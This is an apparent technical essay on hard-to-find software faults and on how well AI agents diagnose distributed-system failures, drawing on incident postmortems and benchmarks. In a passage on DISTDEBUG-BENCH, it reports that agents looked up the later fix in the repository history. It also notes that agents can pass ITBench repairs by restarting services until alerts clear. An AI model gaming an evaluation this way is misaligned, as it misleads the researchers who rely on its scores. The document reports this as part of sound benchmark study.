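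Compilers also have bugs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), researchers at the University of Utah generated random valid C programs, built each one with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. Ordinary programs rarely trigger such bugs because millions of people have already used the same compilers. Compilers for new AI chips have had much less of this testing.

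Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, gave the classic argument that source code alone doesn't determine what runs. Suppose an attacker alters a C compiler so that whenever it compiles the Unix login program, the resulting program accepts a secret password. Anyone reading the compiler's source could see this change, so the attacker adds a second one that makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles itself. The attacker builds this compiler once and then restores the original source. Anyone who uses the altered compiler to compile the clean source gets another altered compiler, and a person could read the source of both the compiler and the login program without finding anything wrong.

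Reproducible builds are a partial defense. Several people compile the same source in the same specified environment, and if their programs match bit for bit, it's unlikely that one person's build machine altered the result. But if they all use Thompson's compiler, their programs will all have the same secret password. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2005) adds an unrelated second compiler. The tester uses it to compile the suspect compiler's source, then uses the result to compile that source again. If the suspect compiler matches its source, the final program should be identical to the one it produces when it compiles itself. The method needs a second compiler without the same trick, and builds that give the same output every time. It can't detect an accidental bug in the compiler's source, which is much more common than Thompson's attack.

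### Anthropic's three faults of August 2025

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping faults in the systems that ran the models. These faults affected the servers that generate Claude's answers, unlike the caching bug that Anthropic described in April 2026.

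The earliest bug began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers. Anthropic had set these servers up for a coming version with a context window of one million tokens, meaning that the model could take into account one million words or pieces of words at once. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests among its servers sent many more to the wrong ones, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others had no trouble. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Anthropic began releasing a fix for the routing on 4 September.

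On 25 August, Anthropic also deployed a misconfiguration to servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. Someone who asked a question in English might get Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some code Claude wrote had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled the change back.

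The remaining fault was a bug in XLA, the compiler that prepares the models to run on TPUs. It had been there for some time, and a change to how Claude chooses its next token exposed it:

1. Claude gives every possible next token a probability and picks one at random. To avoid nonsense, the software first discards the least likely tokens, typically keeping enough to make up 99% or 99.9% of the total probability. The probabilities are spread over several chips, which have to coordinate to sort them.
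2. The models calculate these probabilities as 16-bit numbers. Part of the TPU works natively with 32-bit numbers, so XLA may convert some operations to 32 bits to save time. It does this by default.
3. Two operations that should have agreed on the most likely token could therefore work at different precisions and disagree. The most likely token sometimes dropped out altogether. Anthropic had noticed this in December 2024, in cases where the model should always choose the most likely token, and had added a workaround.
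4. In late August 2025, engineers rewrote the token-selection code to remove the mismatch. They thought they had fixed the root cause, so they also removed the workaround.
5. The workaround had been hiding another fault. The code used an operation called approximate top-*k*, which quickly finds the most likely tokens and may be slightly inaccurate. As XLA compiled it, the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that a server processes together).

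The mismatch in step 3 can lose a token. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.401, which the 16-bit format rounds to about 0.4004. If one operation sets the cutoff at 0.401 using 32 bits, and a second keeps only tokens whose 16-bit value reaches the cutoff, the second operation discards the most likely token, even though the source code for both can be sensible.

Anthropic confirmed that the compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It rolled back the change for Haiku on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. Engineers couldn't reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too. They then switched to exact top-*k*, which is slightly slower, and worked with the XLA team on the compiler.

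### Why evaluations and review didn't reveal the compiler bug

Anthropic's checks before release included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and a trial on a small group of servers. The benchmarks missed the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token. If it writes a strange word in the middle of a calculation, it may still reach the right answer.

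Rare faults are also hard to distinguish from noise. Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests, as the routing fault did at first, and turns half of the affected answers from right to wrong. A model that normally scores 80% on a benchmark would lose about 0.4 percentage points. With 500 questions, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so nobody would notice the drop. The benchmark would need roughly 40,000 questions for the drop to be twice the standard error.

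The compiler bug was intermittent, which was worse than being rare. It depended on which operations ran before and after the faulty one, and even on whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Gray would have called this a Heisenbug. The other two faults produced different symptoms at different rates, so the complaints didn't point to any single cause. Privacy rules also created an access gap, for good reason. They limited the engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the failures.

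Anthropic says little about code review, but a reviewer would have struggled to find fault with the August rewrite. It fixed a real precision problem and removed a workaround for that problem, which would have looked like sensible cleanup. To object, the reviewer would have needed to know that XLA mishandled approximate top-*k* at some batch sizes, which the workaround had hidden from Anthropic's engineers. A careful reviewer could still have asked for a test comparing approximate and exact top-*k* on real TPUs at many batch sizes. A stronger language model might be more likely to ask for this test, but it couldn't have predicted the result from the token-selection code.

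Afterwards, Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its production systems. Running them in production should help most with routing faults, which a test on correctly configured servers can't detect.

### Different libraries and different processors

A program can also fail because it runs with a different version of a library or on a different processor. In 2010, people who had upgraded to Fedora 14, a version of Linux, heard distorted sound from Adobe's Flash player. Flash used memcpy, a standard C function, to copy between overlapping blocks of memory. The function's documentation forbids this, but it had worked for years because the function copied from the start of the block to the end. A new version of the library copied backwards on some processors because this was faster, and so overwrote some of the sound before copying it.

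Flash's code broke the documented rule, so a reviewer could in principle have found the fault before the library changed. The reviewer would have needed to realize that the two blocks could overlap, and whether they do may depend on code in another file. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the fault, because it had no effect with the old library. But a memory checker such as Valgrind, which monitors a program as it runs, reports an overlapping copy even when the result is correct.

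Many projects keep a lock file, which lists the exact version of every library the program uses. A reviewer can see from it which versions will run, if the build uses the file. The reviewer also has to know how those versions behave, and a language model may have finished training before the newest of them were released. An agent that can open the installed library's source can check how it behaves.

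Sometimes the fault is in the processor. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes a case at Facebook in which files went missing after a program decompressed them. Engineers traced the loss to one core of one processor. When computing the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, that core returned 0 instead of 156, although it correctly returned 142 for 1.1⁵². The program treated the 0 as a file's size and skipped the file. The source code and compiler were correct, and the same program worked on other machines, so a more careful code review would not have found the fault.

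### Waiting for the right data or date

Other faults are in the source from the start but appear only with a large amount of data or on a particular date. Joshua Bloch, who wrote the binary search in Java's standard library, described one in 2006. Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle item, and Bloch's code calculated the middle position as (low + high) / 2. Java's ordinary integers stop at 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. The search can therefore crash once the list has about a billion items. The bug had been in the library for about nine years when he described it.

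On 29 February 2012, Microsoft's Azure cloud failed because its software miscalculated an expiry date. When a new virtual machine started, its software created a security certificate that was supposed to last a year. It set the expiry date by adding one to the year, which gave 29 February 2013, a date that doesn't exist. The machines couldn't start, and Azure's automatic recovery treated this as a hardware fault and moved the work to other servers, where the same thing happened.

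An AI reviewer has a good chance of catching both of these faults, because the conditions that trigger them can be worked out from the code and the faults are well known enough to be in its training data. Faults that appear under load are harder to catch in review, because the amount of traffic that triggers them usually depends on the machine.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

Microsoft 365's gateway servers pass traffic from users to services such as Exchange Online, which handles e-mail. In July 2026, Microsoft updated these servers to fix an earlier problem. The update spread worldwide over several weeks and ran for more than three months without any impact, according to the company's preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). On 12 November, it caused an outage that lasted from 16:20 UTC until 16:10 the next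 day (365Fanatic, *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*).

The defect caused lock contention, in which many threads wait for the same lock. Suppose each request holds the lock for one millisecond, so at most 1,000 requests can get through per second. A server can keep up with 900 requests a second, but at 1,100 the queue grows by 100 every second, and after a minute 6,000 requests are waiting and taking up memory. A weaker server might reach some other limit at 600 requests a second, so the queue for the lock would never build up.

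These numbers are invented, but something similar seems to have misled Microsoft's testers. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the contention was worse on newer machines with more cores, and the load tests had concentrated on weaker ones. That is normally sensible because the weakest machines are usually the first to become overloaded. The simulated traffic also differed from what the servers later received, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026).

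Microsoft (2026), in its final report of 20 November, adds that the defect was in Windows, but only in a configuration that Exchange Online used. Anyone who tested standard Windows would have missed it. The report lists three conditions that triggered the defect together:

- Some of the gateway's servers were out of service. The preliminary report put the loss at nearly 14% and blamed an unrelated issue, whereas the final one attributes it to planned maintenance.
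- Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and video service, had moved to the gateway that Exchange Online uses.
- North American traffic was at its peak.

Microsoft says the service could normally have handled all three at once. It also says that releasing the update in stages didn't expose the defect because this combination never occurred during those weeks.

Teams had moved about 15 hours before the main outage, and a few servers failed in between. When a server stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic system sent its users to healthy servers, which made the same failure more likely there. With 14% of servers missing, each remaining server had about 16% more work than usual. At the worst point, more than 80% were unresponsive, so if all the users kept trying, each working server would have faced over five times its normal load. Microsoft divides its infrastructure into separate units with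 gaps between them to contain such failures, but another fault let this one spread between units.

Recovery was slow. When engineers restarted servers, the waiting traffic overwhelmed them again. Rolling back recent updates had no effect because the faulty change was months old. According to Constantin, engineers eventually wrote a new update that restored the earlier Windows code path. They started deploying it about 15 hours after the first major alert.

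An AI reviewer that had read the July change might have warned that the lock could become a bottleneck under heavy traffic, but that is true of almost any busy lock. To show that this one mattered, the reviewer would have needed to know how long threads held it on the newest servers and how much traffic Teams could add. Microsoft had much of this information, though perhaps not in one place. The company said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage (Woodruff, 2026, *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*), so the outage is a good example of a load fault but not evidence about how well AI reviewers find such faults.

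### What researchers have measured

Few tests of language models cover faults of this kind, and most of those concern library versions. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) tests models on completing 328 pieces of Python code, each for a specific version of a library, and runs the completed code. Leading commercial models succeeded on about half. A typical mistake is to call a function by its name from another version, which looks fine to a reader who doesn't have the specified version in mind.

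*Byam* (2025) tested five models on Java projects that no longer compiled after a library update. The best, OpenAI's o3-mini, fixed 78% of the compilation errors but got only 27% of the projects to build again, because one remaining error is enough to stop a build. The prompts included the error message, the faulty line and the differences between the two library versions. A reviewer checking the update before the project is built would have no error message, though an agent could get one by trying the build.

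*EnvBench* (2025) had models install what a project needs to run, leaving out projects that a simple script could set up. The best approach succeeded for 6.7% of 329 Python projects and 29.5% of 665 projects in Java and related languages.

AI-written code sometimes depends on a library that doesn't exist. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code and checked whether the packages the models recommended were real. On average, at least 5.2% of the package names from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models were invented. An attacker can publish a harmful package under a name that models often invent. A reviewer can't tell from the code whether a plausible name is real, but a simple program can look it up in the package registry.

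These results all come from models of 2025 or earlier, and the best models of late 2026 would probably do much better. The results also measure writing, repair and installation, where a compiler or a test can expose a mistake within minutes. There seems to be no published detection rate for AI reviewers on compiler bugs, defective processors or faults that appear only under load. A fair test would be hard to build, because researchers would have to run each program on the right hardware, with the right traffic, to confirm the fault was real.

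## Diagnosing failures in distributed and live systems

Suppose customers of the online shop can't check out. The checkout service is waiting for the stock service, which is waiting for a lock on a database row. The packing service took that lock and never released it. All the error messages come from the checkout service, but the fault is in the packing service.

Failures like this are common in distributed systems, where programs on several machines work together over a network. How well a debugging agent can diagnose them depends partly on what evidence of the failure it can see. Researchers have tested agents given only a failure report and the source code, agents given extra notes or recorded telemetry, and agents that could explore a live system.

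### A failure report and the source code

*DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems, such as Kafka, which passes messages between programs. For each bug, an AI agent gets the original failure report, any attached logs and the source code from before the fix, and has to name the blocks of code that caused the failure. Three people identified the correct blocks by studying the fix. The median block is four lines long, and 46% of the bugs involve more than one block.

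GPT-6 Astra did best, finding 72.6% of the faulty blocks, though Claude Opus 5.5 was effectively tied with it at 71.8%. OpenAI's older o4-mini found 42.1%. Astra often found the right file even when it missed the block, naming 86.1% of the faulty files overall. But it named an average of 3.3 blocks per diagnosis, and fewer than half of them were correct, so a programmer would have to work out which ones to fix. Most of the models ran at medium reasoning effort and might do better at higher settings.

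Many failure reports had no usable stack trace, which is a list of the functions that were running when the program failed. Among these, Astra found 94.8% of the faulty blocks when the report named a faulty method (16 bugs), but 65.6% when it named no faulty method, class or file (42 bugs). The missing name may not explain the whole drop, because naming the faulty method takes some diagnosis, which people probably manage more often for easy bugs.

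Jiang and colleagues examined 20 of GPT-5.4's diagnoses that had scored zero. Sixteen were wrong or incomplete, and the other four explained the failure correctly but pointed to a different place in the code. Scores can also be too high if an agent looks up the answer. In early runs, some agents searched the repository's history for the later fix and retrieved it. A check for the bug's official number flagged 102 of GPT-5.4's 360 attempts. After the researchers deleted the later history, the check flagged four attempts, which they discarded and reran.

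The researchers kept only bugs that seemed possible to diagnose from the report, its attachments and the source code, and left out bugs whose fix was a configuration change. Missing evidence should therefore explain few of the failures in this test. However, the people who made that judgement had access to the fix, and a bug looks easier to diagnose when you know the answer.

### Tunnel vision

Agents often settled on the first plausible explanation and kept looking for support in the same part of the code. Jiang and colleagues call this tunnel vision. One example comes from ZooKeeper, which keeps shared records for a group of servers and relies on a majority of its own servers to agree on each change. The bug report describes this sequence:

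1. Server C, the leader, writes a change to its disk.
2. Servers A and B restart before they receive the change.
3. A and B form a new majority without C.
4. C later restarts and applies the change from its disk.
5. C now has a record that A and B don't have.

The bug report is mostly about leader election, and ZooKeeper keeps much of its election code in one directory. Several agents searched only that directory and produced a coherent explanation that blamed the code there. They missed the function one directory up that shuts a server down. That function keeps the server's old copy of the data in memory, and the copy can then differ from the log on disk.

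Jiang and colleagues also looked at which files agents opened first. In 98 of 124 runs, the final diagnosis included at least one of the first two source files the agent opened. Of those runs, 71 succeeded, compared with 9 of the other 26. This is consistent with tunnel vision but is weak evidence for it, because harder bugs take more searching and have a lower success rate. The numbers might look similar even if agents readily revised their early guesses.

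Small differences in an early search can change the diagnosis. In another ZooKeeper bug, one server's log contained a BufferUnderflowException. In runs where the model searched the logs for the word "Exception", it found this error and went on to find the faulty code. In another run, the same model searched for messages about elections instead and attributed the bug to the code that manages connections.

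Each model attempted every bug three times, and the researchers called a bug flaky if coverage varied by more than 20 percentage points between attempts. Of the 120 bugs, 14 were flaky for Astra and 19 for Opus 5.5. Flakiness was more common when the bug report contained few clues. For GPT-5.5, 12 of the 42 bugs whose reports named no code and included no stack trace were flaky, compared with 2 of the 16 whose reports named a method.

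If someone could always pick the best of the three attempts, Astra's coverage would rise from 72.6% to 76.5% and Opus 5.5's from 71.8% to 78.4%. Inconsistency explains some of the misses, but most occurred in all three attempts. Picking the best attempt is also difficult, because a wrong diagnosis can be as coherent as a right one.

A diagnosis is useful mainly if it leads to a repair. In a small trial with six bugs, a repair agent edited the faulty block in 9 of 18 attempts when it had a good diagnosis, 2 of 18 when it had none, and 0 of 18 when it had a bad one. The good diagnoses clearly helped. A bad diagnosis may be worse than none, but the difference between 2 and 0 could easily be chance.

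### Source code with notes about the failure

*DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on repairing the same distributed-system bugs with different evidence. Each model was given the repository and a description of the symptom in one condition, and the same material plus notes, typically about 250 words long, in the other. A repair counted as successful if it passed a hidden test.

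On the 31 hardest bugs, which require reasoning about several machines or the order of events, the notes raised the average pass rate from 31.0% to 50.0%, and all ten models improved. Of the 310 pairs of runs, 72 changed from failure to success and 13 from success to failure.

| Model | Symptom and source code | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 67.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.6% | 64.5% |
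| GLM 4.7 | 9.7% | 48.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.3% | 38.7% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 6.5% | 29.0% |

The gain from the notes was smaller for easier bugs, at 15 points for the middle difficulty group and 9 for the easiest. The notes also cut agents' average token use per bug from 1.79 million to 0.99 million, while the number of edits stayed about the same.

This gain doesn't isolate the benefit of seeing the running system. The notes can include logs, stack traces and the contents of memory, but also observations about the source code, such as a suspicious function call, that the agent could have found itself. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the notes, and when it chose which code to mention, it did part of the diagnosis. The researchers excluded the fix and any direct pointer to it, but they didn't test the runtime evidence and the code hints separately.

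Individual bugs show more clearly what runtime evidence can do. In one ZooKeeper bug, the system recovered from a crash with the wrong permissions on some records. Nine of the ten models failed to fix it from the source code, but all ten succeeded when the notes included a table of the permissions after a recovery. The agents could run commands, so in principle they could have caused a crash and printed the table themselves, but that is far more work than reading a note.

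For one bug, which froze a program as it shut down, the source code contained everything an agent needed. Kimi K2.5 still took 225 steps and patched the wrong file when it worked without the notes. With the notes, which showed where one thread was stuck, it didn't have to consider every order in which the threads might run, and it fixed the right code in 36 steps.

Accurate evidence can also mislead a model. Kvrocks is a database that can keep a copy of its data on a second server. In one bug, the thread that sends changes to the copy gets stuck, and the unsent changes pile up on disk. The notes correctly reported that disk use had grown past the test's limit of 512 MB. By coincidence, a Kvrocks setting also limits its log of changes to 512 MB by default, and Opus 4.6 kept returning to this match. It worked out the real cause at step 128, had abandoned it by step 158, and in the end only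 lowered some default limits. Without the notes, the same model had changed the right code within 49 steps. Yan and colleagues don't count this as a measured drop in the pass rate, because the repairs made without notes only just passed the test and lacked part of the official fix.

The notes helped most with concurrency bugs, raising the pass rate from 30% to 75%. There were only four such bugs, so the size of that gain is very uncertain.

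### Recorded telemetry

An engineer on call usually starts with telemetry and may not look at the source code until much later. OpenRCA, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether AI agents can diagnose failures from telemetry. It contains 335 failures from company systems, with more than 68 GB of logs, metrics and traces. The agent is given a half-hour period and must identify one or more of the following: the faulty component, the type of fault and the time it began (to within a minute). The best model in the original paper solved about 11% of the cases.

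Gopal and Krishnan (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on the benchmark's three datasets in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* Half an hour of telemetry came to about 2 GB, far more than a model can read, so they first used a conventional program to pick out unusual measurements. They then varied the instructions and background knowledge the model received. The table gives the share of cases in which every requested answer was correct. The Market column covers 78 cases from one of that dataset's two clusters.

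| What GPT-5.2 had | Market | Bank | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA's own agent, which explores the raw data | 16.7% | 27.9% | 29.4% |
| Unusual measurements and a five-step procedure | 14.1% | 27.9% | 35.3% |
| The same, with rules written by hand | 24.4% | 36.8% | 56.9% |
| The same, with rules learned from past failures | 35.9% | – | – |
| Learned rules without the five-step procedure | 42.3% | – | – |

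The rules describe which measurements distinguish one fault from another in this system. Gopal and Krishnan's program learned them from failures on the other Market cluster, given the correct answers. When GPT-5.2 wrote rules from only a list of the faults and measurements, it scored 19.2%. The scores for the hand-written rules on Bank and Telecom are probably too high, because the researchers wrote those rules using some of the failures they were tested on.

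On the other Market cluster, the faulty component had unusual measurements in 69 of 70 cases. So the telemetry nearly always contained some trace of the fault, though many healthy components also look unusual during a failure. The model often lacked knowledge of how this particular system behaves when it breaks. An engineer who has looked after the system for a year has that knowledge, but a more capable model, or one with more telemetry, wouldn't automatically have it.

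The five-step procedure seems to have hurt the model's performance. One step instructed the model to prefer the component whose trouble began first, which is sensible because causes come before effects, but many of the half-hour periods may have begun with lingering effects of the previous fault. When Gopal and Krishnan removed only that instruction, the Market score rose from 14.1% to 24.4%, and the median error in the start time fell from 700 seconds to 34. This was a single run on one cluster, so the exact improvement is uncertain.

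Researchers disagree about how freely a model should explore telemetry. *EviRCA* (2026) also uses a conventional program to extract evidence and a language model only for the final reasoning, on the grounds that free exploration is costly and unstable. But *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports that simple set-ups diagnose failures better than carefully hand-crafted agents. Both could be right about different models, since a weak model more easily misses the relevant evidence in 2 GB of data.

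### Live test systems

An agent that has only a recording of a failure can't collect new data or see what happens after a repair. Benchmarks such as AIOpsLab, ITBench and SREGym let the agent work on a running system instead. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) has 90 problems on live Kubernetes clusters. The agent can query metrics, logs and traces, run commands, try a repair and watch the result. It submits a diagnosis and then a repair.

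| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% |
| Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% |
| Stratus with Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% |

Of these problems, 34 come from AIOpsLab and ITBench. Claude Code completely solved 60.8% of those 34, and Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 solved 63.7%. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* cites ITBench-AA, a 2026 benchmark by Artificial Analysis and IBM on which frontier models scored below 50%. The models in the table date from early 2026, and the best models of late 2026 would probably do better.

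The agents did much worse on 13 problems with faults that the older benchmarks don't cover. Claude Code solved 28.2% of these completely and Codex solved 15.4%. In one problem, a disk returned occasional read errors. Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling in every run, and neither suggested checking the disk.

Some of the new problems involve a failure that continues after its trigger has gone. Suppose the shop's checkout service waits 50 milliseconds for a reply from the stock service and then retries up to 30 times. A brief slowdown causes many requests to time out at once, and their retries keep the stock service too busy to answer in time, so the retries continue after the original slowdown ends. Clark and colleagues built a problem with these settings. A full explanation of such a failure has to connect the retry settings with the shortage of capacity. The agents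 reliably found the application's part in these failures, but none identified both causes. In one run, Codex found the shortage and then dismissed the application's part as a side effect.

Real systems also have minor faults unrelated to the failure under investigation. When Clark and colleagues added some, Claude Code's rate of correct diagnosis fell from 72.6% to 62.6% and Codex's from 70.0% to 59.3%. All the agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause, and in several cases they found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it. This again looks like tunnel vision, even though the agents could have kept investigating. On the 13 new problems, however, the share that Claude Code solved completely rose from 28.2% to 48.7% with the extra faults, which probably means that 13 problems are too few for a reliable comparison.

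A successful repair doesn't show that the agent understood the failure. Without the extra faults, Claude Code repaired 84% of the problems it had diagnosed correctly, but also 54% of those it hadn't. Sometimes it corrected its diagnosis along the way, and sometimes a familiar remedy worked anyway. Clark and colleagues point out that an agent can pass 8 of the 18 repair problems in ITBench by repeatedly restarting services until the alert clears. In the online shop, restarting the packing service would release its lock and let customers check out until the failure recurred.

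### Eight incidents in production

In a test system, researchers choose the fault and usually make sure that it leaves evidence. Pinto describes Claude Code working on a real system, where nobody had done either. The system sends marketing messages by WhatsApp, SMS and e-mail for a large technology company. Over ten days, the team used Claude Code on eight incidents involving the system's database.

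The agent could read and change all of the source code and run the tests. It had much less access in production. It could search some logs, but others required a browser login it didn't have. It could write database queries, but a person had to run them, and a lock might disappear before the results came back. It couldn't restart a service or run commands inside the database.

The agent eventually diagnosed all eight incidents correctly. Its first diagnosis was right in the three that didn't depend on concurrency, although one repair fixed only the symptom. It first misdiagnosed the five that did depend on concurrency, and Pinto found an access gap in all five and a reasoning error in four.

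| What went wrong | Missing access | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|
| An update timed out waiting for a lock that its own program held | Live view of locks | None |
| The program failed to release a lock on a campaign | Live view of locks | The first guess contradicted the source code |
| Messages went out too slowly | Live measurements of throughput | The agent didn't check a limit in the repository |
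| A clean-up job deleted rows that another process was about to update | A clear indication of which environment the agent was in | The agent fixed on an old, unrelated problem |
| A retry after a deadlock discarded unsaved work | The full deadlock report | The agent misunderstood what a database rollback undoes |

The slow messages took the longest to explain. Over several days, the agent proposed six causes:

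1. It suspected the checks that the program makes before sending. These took 0.34 seconds for 100 rows, which was far too little to explain the delay.
2. It suspected the scheduler's timing, but changing it didn't speed anything up.
3. It suspected a limit of three batches per pass. The program was managing only two, so the limit wasn't holding it back.
4. It suspected that some messages were ineligible and stuck in the queue. But the campaigns were finishing, with 11,476 messages sent and none waiting.
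5. It suspected a limit on volume, but nobody had set one for any active campaign.
6. It shortened the time that the program waits before reclaiming abandoned messages. This made no difference, so it undid the change.

The real cause was a limit on retries. Each time the scheduler ran, the program retried work for at most five campaign runs, which wasn't enough when many runs were finishing together. The team raised the limit to eight by changing one line of configuration.

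Pinto records both a reasoning error and an access gap in this incident. The limit was in a deployment file in the repository, so the agent could have read it on the first day. But a limit of five is harmless when only three runs are waiting, and the agent needed live measurements to see that the program kept reaching it. Still, a careful engineer with the same access might have listed every limit in the repository and asked for a measurement of each, which would probably have been quicker than trying one idea at a time.

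The deadlock was a clearer case of missing access. The database had recorded which transactions were waiting for each other, but the application's log truncated the report. The agent could see that one process was waiting for a row, but not which process held it. The full report was in the database server's log, which the agent couldn't open. The agent therefore made the program retry after a deadlock without knowing the cause, and the rollback in that retry caused a new failure.

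Wrong guesses took a long time to rule out because the agent often had to release a change to test an idea. A release took about 12 minutes to pass through the company's checks, and then the team had to wait for the problem to recur. In one incident, the agent had to release new code to see which locks the database was holding.

Pinto's study is seriously limited because it covers one team and one system, and six of the eight incidents involved the same locking and transaction code. The five incidents with false starts were the same five that Pinto classified as concurrency incidents. An exact match would have a 1 in 56 chance of occurring if the false starts had fallen at random among eight unrelated incidents, but these incidents were related, and Pinto classified them after learning how each one ended. For example, Pinto counted the slow messages as a concurrency incident because the retry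 limit mattered only under simultaneous load, but another researcher might have called them a configuration fault.

Pinto, a company employee, had also directed the agent, and nobody else checked the classifications. About 79% of the model calls went to an open-weight DeepSeek model and 17% to Claude Opus. Pinto didn't record which model produced which guess, so a stronger model might have avoided some of the reasoning errors.

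### Poor reasoning or missing access

Pinto concludes that lack of access limited the agent more than poor reasoning did. If that is true in general, a company that wants better diagnoses should give its agents better evidence before paying for a stronger model.

Benchmarks provide the main evidence for poor reasoning. Jiang and colleagues chose bugs that an agent should be able to diagnose from the material provided, and the best model still missed more than a quarter of the faulty blocks. In SREGym, agents could query a live system but sometimes dismissed the evidence they needed. Models also differ widely when given the same evidence. With only the symptom and source code, their pass rates in Yan and colleagues' test ranged from 6.5% to 51.6%.

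Pinto argues that these benchmarks can't reveal the problem found in production, where the decisive fact may be out of reach or may never have been recorded. The benchmarks supply the evidence by design, so failures on them show how hard that evidence is to find and interpret. This is a good objection to treating benchmark scores as a measure of reasoning in the field. But a study that looks for access gaps, as Pinto's does, is likely to find them, because an agent with restricted access to production will usually lack something relevant.

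It also helps to separate several situations that people might describe as missing evidence or poor reasoning:

| What happened to the evidence | Example | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The agent couldn't reach it | The full deadlock report in Pinto's study | Access to the database server's log |
| The agent could reach it but didn't look | The exception in ZooKeeper's log | A broader search |
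| The agent saw it and misread it | The disk growth in Kvrocks | Better reasoning |
| The agent saw it but didn't know what it meant for this system | Many of the OpenRCA failures | Knowledge of how the system fails |

Only the deadlock report was strictly an access gap. A stronger model would probably help most with searching and interpretation. It could also reduce some access gaps by asking a person for the right log or adding code to record the missing information.

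Yan and colleagues' results suggest that better evidence and better models both help. Yan and colleagues emphasise that the notes raised the pass rate more for weak models, by 24.2 percentage points for the four weakest and 17.7 for the four strongest. But the weak models had more failures to fix. As a share of the bugs each group had failed to repair without the notes, the gain was about 29% for the weakest and 32% for the strongest. The notes therefore still helped the stronger models, although some of this benefit may have come from hints about the source code.

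To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to vary both the model and what it can access on the same production incidents, as Pinto proposes. They could test a weaker and a stronger model, first with the access an agent normally has and then with the full record of locks, deadlocks and measurements. The invented success rates below show how the results might differ.

| Explanation | Weaker model, usual access | Weaker model, full access | Stronger model, usual access | Stronger model, full access |
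|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access is the limit | 30% | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Reasoning is the limit | 30% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Each helps separately | 30% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Only the combination helps | 30% | 30% | 30% | 70% |

The extra evidence would have to be raw runtime data, without a model's comments on the code. Some runs should include true but irrelevant evidence, to check whether the agent benefits from the facts or just from a prompt to look further. Each combination would need several runs, because the same agent can reach different diagnoses of the same bug. Researchers should also count the wrong diagnoses along the way, since Pinto's agent always got the right answer in the end and scoring only that answer would have missed its earlier mistakes.

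It would also help to record which evidence each agent examined. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) does something similar for 754 recorded incidents, scoring both whether the agent collected the necessary evidence and whether its diagnosis was correct. This can distinguish an agent that never opened the right log from one that misunderstood it.

The hardest part would be obtaining suitable incidents. A recording of an incident contains only the data that someone thought to collect, so an agent could find out which process held a lock at 10:42 only if the system had saved that information. Researchers could avoid this problem by running the incident again, but they would then have to recreate the production load that caused it.

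## Tools that let a reviewer observe the fault

Programmers can observe how a program behaves when it runs, before an incident occurs, with tools that watch its memory, force its threads to run in unusual orders, or record a run in enough detail to repeat it. These tools produce mostly text, which an AI reviewer or debugging agent can read.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
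| Race detector | A test, and a program built to report its memory accesses | Pairs of accesses that nothing keeps apart |
| Randomised scheduler | A test and a program | An interleaving that makes the program fail, if the scheduler hits on one |
| Model checker | A simplified model of the system, and rules it must never break | The steps that lead to a broken rule |
| Deterministic simulation | A system that can run on a simulated clock, network and disk | A number that reproduces the failing run |
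| Record and replay | A recording of a failing run | The same run, as often as anyone wants to examine it |
| Staged release | A new version and a small share of live traffic | Error rates for the new and old versions |

### How a race detector works

An online shop's count of the day's orders has a data race if two checkout threads can update it at once without a lock. A test might run thousands of times without miscounting. A race detector can find the fault even in a run where the updates don't collide, because it checks whether anything forces one update to come after the other.

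Computer scientists call this forced order "happens-before". One step happens before another if the same thread runs both in that order, or if synchronisation links them, as when one thread releases a lock and another then acquires it. A chain of these links also puts its first step before its last. In a data race, neither of the two accesses happens before the other.

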